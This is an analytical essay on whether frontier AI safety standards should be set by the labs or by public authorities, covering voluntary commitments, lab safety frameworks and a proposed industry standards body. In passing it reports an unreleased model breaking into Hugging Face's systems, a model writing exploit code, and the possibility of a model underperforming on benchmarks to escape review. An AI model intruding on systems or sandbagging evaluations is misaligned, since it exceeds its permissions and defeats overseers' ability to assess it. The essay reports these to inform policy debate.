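# Industry Self-Regulation or Public Accountability for Frontier AI: The Cartel and Open-Source Objections to Standards Run by the Labs

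## What the dispute is about

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them are called labs. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with its competitors Anthropic and Google on a body to set safety standards for these models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, had called the leading American labs a cartel.

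Both sides agree that AI needs rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepted the need for guardrails and said the dispute is over who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. The positions range from self-regulation to public accountability. Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, and no public body can overrule them. Under public accountability, a public authority sets or approves the rules, people outside the companies' control check compliance, and companies that break the rules can be penalized.

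Few participants want purely private or purely public regulation. The labs' plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers under federal supervision. The plan's opponents want different things. Gomez expects solutions to come from the public and government in consultation with industry, as Karadeglia and Lord reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Yet he also praised President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI risk as hoaxes, for opposing self-regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international safety rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

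### Four powers and four regimes

"Setting standards" covers four powers that different bodies could hold. The first is writing the rules, for example that a model must not help an untrained person make a biological weapon. This includes deciding which models the rule covers and how much help is too much. The second is running the tests, which involves choosing the tasks, getting access to the model before release, and keeping or publishing the results. The third is deciding what happens when a model fails, whether that is a delay, an extra safeguard or nothing. The fourth is punishing breaches, for instance by fining a lab that skipped the test or hid its result. A lab can follow every rule and still have its model fail an honest test, but it may well commit a breach if it releases a model untested, even a harmless one.

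The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all want regulation that has outsiders examine models before release, but they disagree about who should decide. Each had published a proposal by July 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, that could block model releases from the start. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling in the American market. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum under American leadership that would certify countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage.

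The same four powers can be used to rank regimes from least to most public control. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, usually funded by its members, that makes and enforces rules for an industry. Co-regulation divides the work between industry and the state. According to Cullen International's *New benchmark on co-regulatory systems for the protection of minors in Europe* (2019), it differs from self-regulation in that the state gives the mandate, holds reserve powers to enforce the system, or both. The table gives a typical arrangement for each regime.

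| Regime | Writes the rule | Runs the test | Decides after a failure | Punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | The company | The company, or a tester it picks | The company | The company |
| SRO under a public supervisor | The private body, with the supervisor's approval | The private body | The private body; the supervisor can reverse it | The private body, then the supervisor |
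| Co-regulation | Industry, within aims the state sets | Companies or outside assessors | Companies first; the state can step in | A public authority |
| Statute with an agency | Legislature and agency | The agency, or testers it approves | The agency | The agency and the courts |

Prosser (2008), in *Self-regulation, Co-regulation and the Audio-Visual Media Services Directive*, objected to such a scale because its two ends rarely exist in practice, real regimes mix several approaches, and tight definitions of the types do not help. He is probably right about whole regimes, such as the European Union's AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), industry has a substantial part in shaping the technical standards and codes of practice that turn the Act's general requirements into concrete duties. Designated public authorities enforce those duties, though providers keep wide discretion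 over how they comply. The scale works better for one power at a time, since the Act sits near the private end for writing rules and near the public end for enforcing them.

### The argument for letting industry go first

Defenders of lab-run standards seldom set their case out as an argument, but it has roughly these premises:

1. Frontier models change within months.
2. The labs hold the knowledge, the computing power and the access to unreleased models that good tests require.
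3. Legislatures and agencies take years to act.
4. A rough standard now does more good than a better one later.
5. Therefore the labs should write the standards and run the tests now, at least until public rules arrive.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the fullest defence of something close to industry self-regulation, although its scheme gives government a role. Government would license several competing private bodies, which would certify labs that chose to join. Certified labs would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

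He is hard to fault on the pace of change. He expected the price of any given capability to fall about tenfold in a year, and he pointed out that many legal thresholds were drafted before developers began training models to reason at length and would have missed those models entirely. Hassabis suggested a practical response in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*: revising the tests perhaps every quarter. No legislature revises rules that often, though an agency with delegated powers conceivably could.

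The premise about knowledge is weaker than it looks. Hassabis wants industry money because large-scale testing needs scarce talent and a lot of computing power, and Ball adds that Congress has underfunded even the export-control office, whose work both parties support. But Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able experts on public salaries. Access differs from knowledge because a law can compel it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual instruments: mandatory disclosure, audits, site investigations and whistleblower protection.

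The record supports the defenders' claim that legislatures are slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) gives three examples. Hydraulic gold mining had wrecked much of the Sacramento Valley before a court stopped it in 1884. The Securities and Exchange Commission was created in 1934, five years after the crash. Doctors knew of black lung in the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. Congress had still passed no meaningful AI law in July 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), and Hassabis told the paper that case-by-case dealings with government over each release could not last. But the historical examples also weaken the defenders' case, because each industry was largely left to itself in the meantime. A defender of lab-run standards needs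 to explain why this interval would go better.

The case for self-regulation therefore depends mostly on the claim that a rough standard now is better than a good one later. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) makes a modest version of this claim, that self-regulation fills gaps "at least in the interim". Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called industry self-regulation "an important first step" and said in the same abstract that government would have to follow. They described progressively stronger measures: voluntary certification, then a supervisory authority that can issue fines, then a licence to deploy or even to develop. On their account, early private standards lay the groundwork for later law, much as European product-safety law has relied on technical standards since the 1980s.

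That assumes the first step leads to a second. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) doubt the value of quick fixes in this field. Programmers take on technical debt when they ship patched-up code to meet a deadline, which makes each new feature harder to add than the last. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the federal government has built up the same debt in technology policy by stretching laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and they want a new expert agency instead. They criticize federal improvisation rather than private standards, but their concern applies to both, because an interim body acquires staff, members and habits that can make it harder to replace.

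The labs' speed and inside knowledge support, at most, letting them write the rules and run the tests, though some readers infer more. These advantages have little bearing on who should punish a breach, since a court can fine a company for concealing a test result without knowing how to train a model. They also don't address the reasons *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives against relying on self-regulation. Those reasons are that market pressure pushes developers to spend too little on safety, that outsiders bear part of the harm from an accident, and that democratic governments ought to have a say over a technology with such effects on society. The last reason would hold even if the labs' standards were excellent.

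### Capture, cartel and cost

Critics of the labs' plan tend to raise three objections together. It helps to consider them separately, because each can be true while the other two are false.

Regulatory capture means that a rule-making body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In the classic statement of the idea, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation, as a rule, "is designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler's argument began with the power to coerce, which the state has and firms do not. An industry can ask the state for cash, but cash attracts newcomers who then share it. Barriers against newcomers are worth more, so he predicted that every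 industry with enough political power would seek control over entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

A democracy may allow this because each measure costs the ordinary voter a little and brings the industry a lot. The voter has no reason to study the matter or campaign on it, while the industry has every reason to supply votes and money. A representative who refuses industries their favours therefore makes determined enemies and gains few supporters. ProMarket (2021) traces this step of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. None of this requires bribery. Ball describes a gentler route, in which regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do.

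Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He found that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where railroads ran long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. Those three factors accounted for about half the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He admitted that his results on when states began to license occupations were not robust. A later ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman accepts Stigler's insight without his absolutism. In Peltzman's reading, a rule may do some good for health or safety and still shelter large firms from competition.

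Public regulators are also at risk of capture. Stigler was writing about public agencies, and Ball uses the same theory to argue against a central AI regulator, which he fears would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, schools and media companies as well as from the labs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds that capture is more likely where innovation is rapid, where industry knows more than its regulators, and where a few firms hold most of the resources. Two of those conditions are premises in the case for lab-run standards. Anyone who accepts that case therefore accepts that any AI regulator, public or private, is at high risk of capture, so that risk alone is not enough to choose between them.

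Stigler's analysis can direct attention to safeguards. He noticed that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. He also observed that public procedure is slow and lets outsiders take part. A private body has none of these checks unless its founders write them in. Hassabis's proposal to give board seats to independent experts and open-source representatives would supply some of them.

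A cartel is a group of rivals that agree to limit output, raise prices or exclude competitors. Salop (2006), in *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard*, distinguishes two kinds of conduct that the word can cover: collusion, in which firms cooperate to restrict their own output, and exclusion, in which they raise their competitors' costs or cut their competitors' revenues. The distinction matters here because Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger were serious enough. An agreed slowdown is on its face a restriction of output, even if the only motive is fear of an accident. It would also not require a captured regulator, since rivals can collude without any regulator.

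Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a firm can drive competitors out by making their business more expensive, without cutting its own prices. Regulation is a convenient way to do this, because a rule that costs a large firm little may be a heavy burden on a small one. The large firm may not have to argue for the rule alone. Yandle observes in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors* that consumer and environmental groups often support such rules without seeing their effect on competition. A legislature could also pass a safety law that has this effect without being lobbied or intending to limit competition. On the other hand, Ball remarks that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, though he wrote before the labs' plans of 2026.

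The developers with the most to lose are those who release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They cannot recall a released model and usually cannot see how people use it. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can meet a duty to monitor users for criminal requests, at some expense, but an open-weight developer often cannot. Ball says a guarantee that safeguards will stay in place is often impossible for them too, because anyone who holds the parameters can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power.

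The same facts are also the safety argument for treating open models differently. Anderljung and colleagues recount that in 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. They consider open release an important public good but suggest holding back potentially dangerous models until they can be deployed safely. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but acknowledged that this could change. Hassabis's proposal would cover both open and closed frontier models and exempt everything below the frontier. The value of that exemption depends on who updates the threshold. Ball warns that if the threshold stays fixed while the technology advances, it will eventually cover small firms that cannot afford to comply.

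The same five questions apply to company pledges, a brokers' regulator and a nuclear safety club: who writes the rules; who runs the tests, and with what access; who pays the people doing both; who can overrule the body when it is wrong or too lenient; and who is left out, whether a smaller competitor, an open-weight developer or the public that bears the risk. On the third question, Stigler thought a commission would change only if its members' rewards stopped depending on their services to the industry.

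## The labs' voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

Company pledges are the longest-running test of self-regulation in AI. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Cohere, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

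The text was short and left much unspecified. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their promises. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a lab could release a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 without the commitments applying to it. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, so they were the kind of interim measure that defenders of self-regulation have in mind.

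Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for frontier AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety practice and lets its members share information about risks, but it does not police their conduct.

The pledges became more specific at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, again including Cohere, promised to publish safety frameworks in which each would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

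### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with first proposing such policies. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

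The process has four steps. The weapons rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrate them. First, the lab defines a capability threshold, in this case the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Second, it tests its models for that capability. Third, if a model reaches the threshold, the lab must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic's include classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights. Fourth, someone decides whether the test results and safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

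The second step matters a great deal because testers cannot tell from a phrase like "significantly help" what score counts. Until October 2024 Anthropic specified some of its evaluations in advance. It then replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is still far enough from the threshold because, it said, the most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them beforehand. That is a fair reason when the technology moves so fast, but a test fixed in advance is also one of the few things that would let an outsider notice if a company had changed the threshold.

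### Who decides, and who can waive a requirement

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, only afterwards. But if a decision depends heavily on the argument that other labs' models already pose much of the danger, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The Trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

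The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the second, published in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether to deploy. The leadership decides, and it can overrule the group. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further safety reviews at each stage from research to release, overseen by a board committee.

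Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the hardest of the three to assess on this point. The company has extended it to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models in internal use. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it remains unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

None of these arrangements lets an outsider veto an ordinary release. Anthropic's Trust comes closest, and Anthropic's formal safeguards are clearly stronger than those at the other two labs. But each company can also waive any commitment in its framework by amending it. Anthropic's board approves amendments after consulting the Trust, but does not need the Trust's consent.

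### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether companies had kept the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

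The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, although half of them make no images or audio and so met much of this commitment by default. The eight that make images or audio averaged 84 percent.

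The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9 percent, which cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds.) They did little better on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

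These numbers measure disclosure, so a zero does not prove that a company broke a promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, no company had promised to publish evidence, and a lab with excellent security has some reason to keep the details private. The scoring was also lenient, since a company got credit for a step in the right direction even if the rest of its conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. There is also no baseline for what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they would surely have done anyway to sell them.

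The study shows that, some seventeen months after the first signatures, a careful outsider who read everything the companies had published could not tell how many promises they had kept. This is a serious defect because embarrassment is the only sanction for breaking them.

Anthropic has also reported on its own compliance. In October 2024 it reviewed the first year of its policy and listed four lapses (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It had also replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, and had not designed one set of tests to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the danger minimal in all four cases, which seems right on these facts, and it deserves credit for publishing the list when no law required it to. But it responded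 to two of the lapses partly by relaxing the rules. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, and it dropped the numerical margin from the new policy.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, assesses the quality of companies' practices rather than whether they match a pledge. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for safety frameworks was Anthropic's B-. No company scored above a D+ for its plans for existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes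 that could threaten humanity.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. Companies earn credit on two of the indicators for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Those two indicators can hardly explain the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 points and Mistral's 0.33, but they are a reason not to make much of small differences.

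The comments on individual frameworks are more useful than the grades. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name Zhipu, still had not published a framework two years later. It failed to keep its promise, and the only consequence appears to have been a poor grade.

### Commitments under competition

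The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger line. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

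Labs soon began to cite their rivals' conduct in their frameworks as a reason for exceptions. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

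The third condition is weaker than it sounds. Once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one adds less to the total risk than the first did, so the condition is easier to meet when the rival is more reckless. If several labs adopted clauses like this, the least careful lab could lower the requirements for all the others.

Anthropic made the largest change when it rewrote its policy, effective 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other labs did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own. It cites a collective action problem: if one careful lab stops while the others go on, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab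 can no longer do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Commentators disagreed about whether this was a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense of the change written in a personal capacity, noted that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned from the start that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, because the commitments Anthropic gave up included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Both descriptions are accurate. A promise that its maker may withdraw when it becomes hard to keep is still worth something, but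 less than most readers of the 2023 policy probably supposed.

Some commitments to delay survived. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also hold back if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are worse. Neither commitment covers a careless rival that is close behind, which is the situation the rewrite was about. In that case, Anthropic commits only to strongly consider a pause.

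Several revisions came just as a requirement was about to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its next level of security did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated that level later the same month. On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The comprehensive rewrite followed two weeks later. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

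The companies may have revised their rules because they had learned more. A company learns most about a threshold when it gets near it, and in 2023 nobody had seen the models these rules were for. The companies may also have revised the rules to avoid being constrained by them. The same facts fit both explanations, and as long as the company that must obey a rule also revises it, outsiders have little means of telling them apart.

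The threshold for automated research is now the most instructive example, because Anthropic has announced that its models have met it. One of the two ways to meet it is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers concerned, at METR and Anthropic,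 leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold leads to a set of company projects, such as logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for trouble, and to an outside review whenever the company heavily redacts a risk report. It does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

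### What the labs did without being made to

The frameworks do have some effect on conduct. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. By then, an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had determined that its coming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI accepted the delays and the extra computing partly because of a threshold it had written for itself.

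Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and used the time in part to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The difference gives a rough idea of how much less a lab will do alone than it thinks all labs should do together.

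No one outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentator objected that only Anthropic knew the original starting date and only Anthropic will decide when the safety work is finished. The commentator conceded that the company had described a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law, rather than the safety framework, therefore makes the claim believable.

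*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends voluntary action as a "Race to the Top", in which one lab shows that a safety practice is feasible and competition for staff, customers and good press pushes the others to copy it. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. More recently, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House accord of 2026 then called for similar steps across the industry. Amodei is an interested party, but his account fits the spread of safety frameworks fairly well. One lab had a framework in September 2023, and sixteen had promised one by May 2024. Four labs have also weakened their pause pledges, which suggests that retreats can spread too.

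The best argument for the frameworks is that parts of them later became legal duties. They existed before any law on frontier models, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. By May 2026 OpenAI (2026) was publishing a separate document explaining how its practices matched the Californian and European requirements. METR (2025) had already drafted a template framework, taken mainly from the European code of practice and secondarily from SB 53 and the common elements of the labs' own policies. This is roughly the sequence Anderljung and colleagues hoped for in 2023. Without the frameworks, legislators would have had to invent the form of these duties themselves and would probably have taken longer.

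But this defence supports using the frameworks as drafts for the law, not as a replacement for it. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in the policy that gave up its unconditional pledge. It wrote that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. It envisaged national regulation, with independent standards bodies and auditors filling in until then.

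Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the leading labs a cartel, published its own safety framework in February 2025, after signing the Seoul commitments. The framework focuses more on the risks of business use, such as insecure code, than on thresholds for weapons of mass destruction. Wang and colleagues gave the company 43 percent on the White House commitments, below the average, and a zero for the security of its model weights. Having a framework is consistent with Gomez's complaint, which is about a few large labs writing standards for everyone else. A framework that binds only the company that wrote it cannot keep a competitor out of the market or raise its costs.

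## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Common standards for every frontier developer could relieve the pressure that led the labs to weaken their own frameworks, because no lab would have to be careful alone. They could also burden the labs' competitors. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to set such standards, overseen by the federal government. Ten weeks later, news reports described a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a similar body without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

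### Two federal orders in June

Hassabis made his proposal after a confused few weeks in Washington. In May the White House postponed an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded it to do so. Musk denied this. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* sets out the competing accounts, including one in which Sacks worried that a voluntary review of new models could become mandatory.

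Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, seems designed to meet that worry. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

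Ten days later the government used export controls to force two models off the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

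The directive did not explain the security concern. Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. TechCentral traced it to researchers at Amazon who, by Anthropic's account, had only asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same, and that withdrawing models for that reason would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter contained no evidence or argument against it.

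More testing would probably not have prevented the shutdown. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had together spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards. But nobody had settled which finding would justify withdrawing a model, who would decide or how the company could contest the decision. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so through a fair and transparent statutory process. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

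### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown had been "a bit of a wake-up call". His standards body would settle some of the open questions in advance.

The body would first decide which models to cover by choosing benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and setting thresholds that it would update as models improved. A model that met the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Benchmark scores track what a model can do more closely than the computing power used to train it, which is a common legal measure. However, a developer near a threshold could let its model underperform to escape review. Hassabis instead expects companies to want the label for its prestige. He may be right while review is voluntary, but the label will look less attractive, especially to a small developer, once a failed review can close the American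 market.

The body would encourage frontier labs to publish technical details of their models, keep strong internal security, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research. The labs had already promised the White House some of this in 2023.

Labs would then voluntarily share new models with the body before release. As in the June executive order, they would do so at most 30 days ahead, with no minimum. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They would also check whether models acting as agents try to get round their safeguards or deceive people, and whether models write out their reasoning in a form humans can read. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would take part in tests related to national security.

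At first the body would develop these tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would build the expertise to write held-out tests, which developers do not see in advance and so cannot train their models to pass. The labs would therefore have the most influence while the body is still working out what a good test looks like. There may be no alternative in the short run, if the necessary skills are as concentrated in the labs as Hassabis thinks. A fixed date for ending the arrangement would help, but he does not give one.

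The largest change would come when review stopped being voluntary. Hassabis wrote that once the process had proved "effective and robust", frontier models could have to pass it before their developers deployed them in the American market. He did not explain who would make that judgment or where the legal power to require review would come from. The June order expressly does not grant that power, so Congress would probably have to act, though its slowness is one of the main reasons for wanting such a body.

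Until then, the body would depend on goodwill. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks this is a serious weakness. As TechCentral reported, he pointed out that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because ignoring their standards carried real penalties.

Most of the money would come from industry. Under the written proposal, the board would "include" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, which still allows an industry majority. Hassabis went further in his interview with Axios, describing a board with an independent majority and Turing Award winners, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. A founding charter would need to require that independent majority and specify who appoints the independent members.

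If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. The proposal has no rules for what would trigger a slowdown, how long it could last or who could end it.

The rules would apply to frontier models from any country, but TechCentral noted that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Control over the American market gives some leverage over a company that sells access to its model there, but much less over an open-weight developer. Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control. He also expects risks from the big labs' closed models, but his scheme would have much more leverage over those.

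A published protocol would have given Anthropic a better idea of what counted as failure, and a procedure for fixing flaws after release. It might not have prevented the June shutdown, because a standards body would not take away the government's export-control powers. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that an administration could use against any inconvenient lab.

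### How the plan lost its federal overseer

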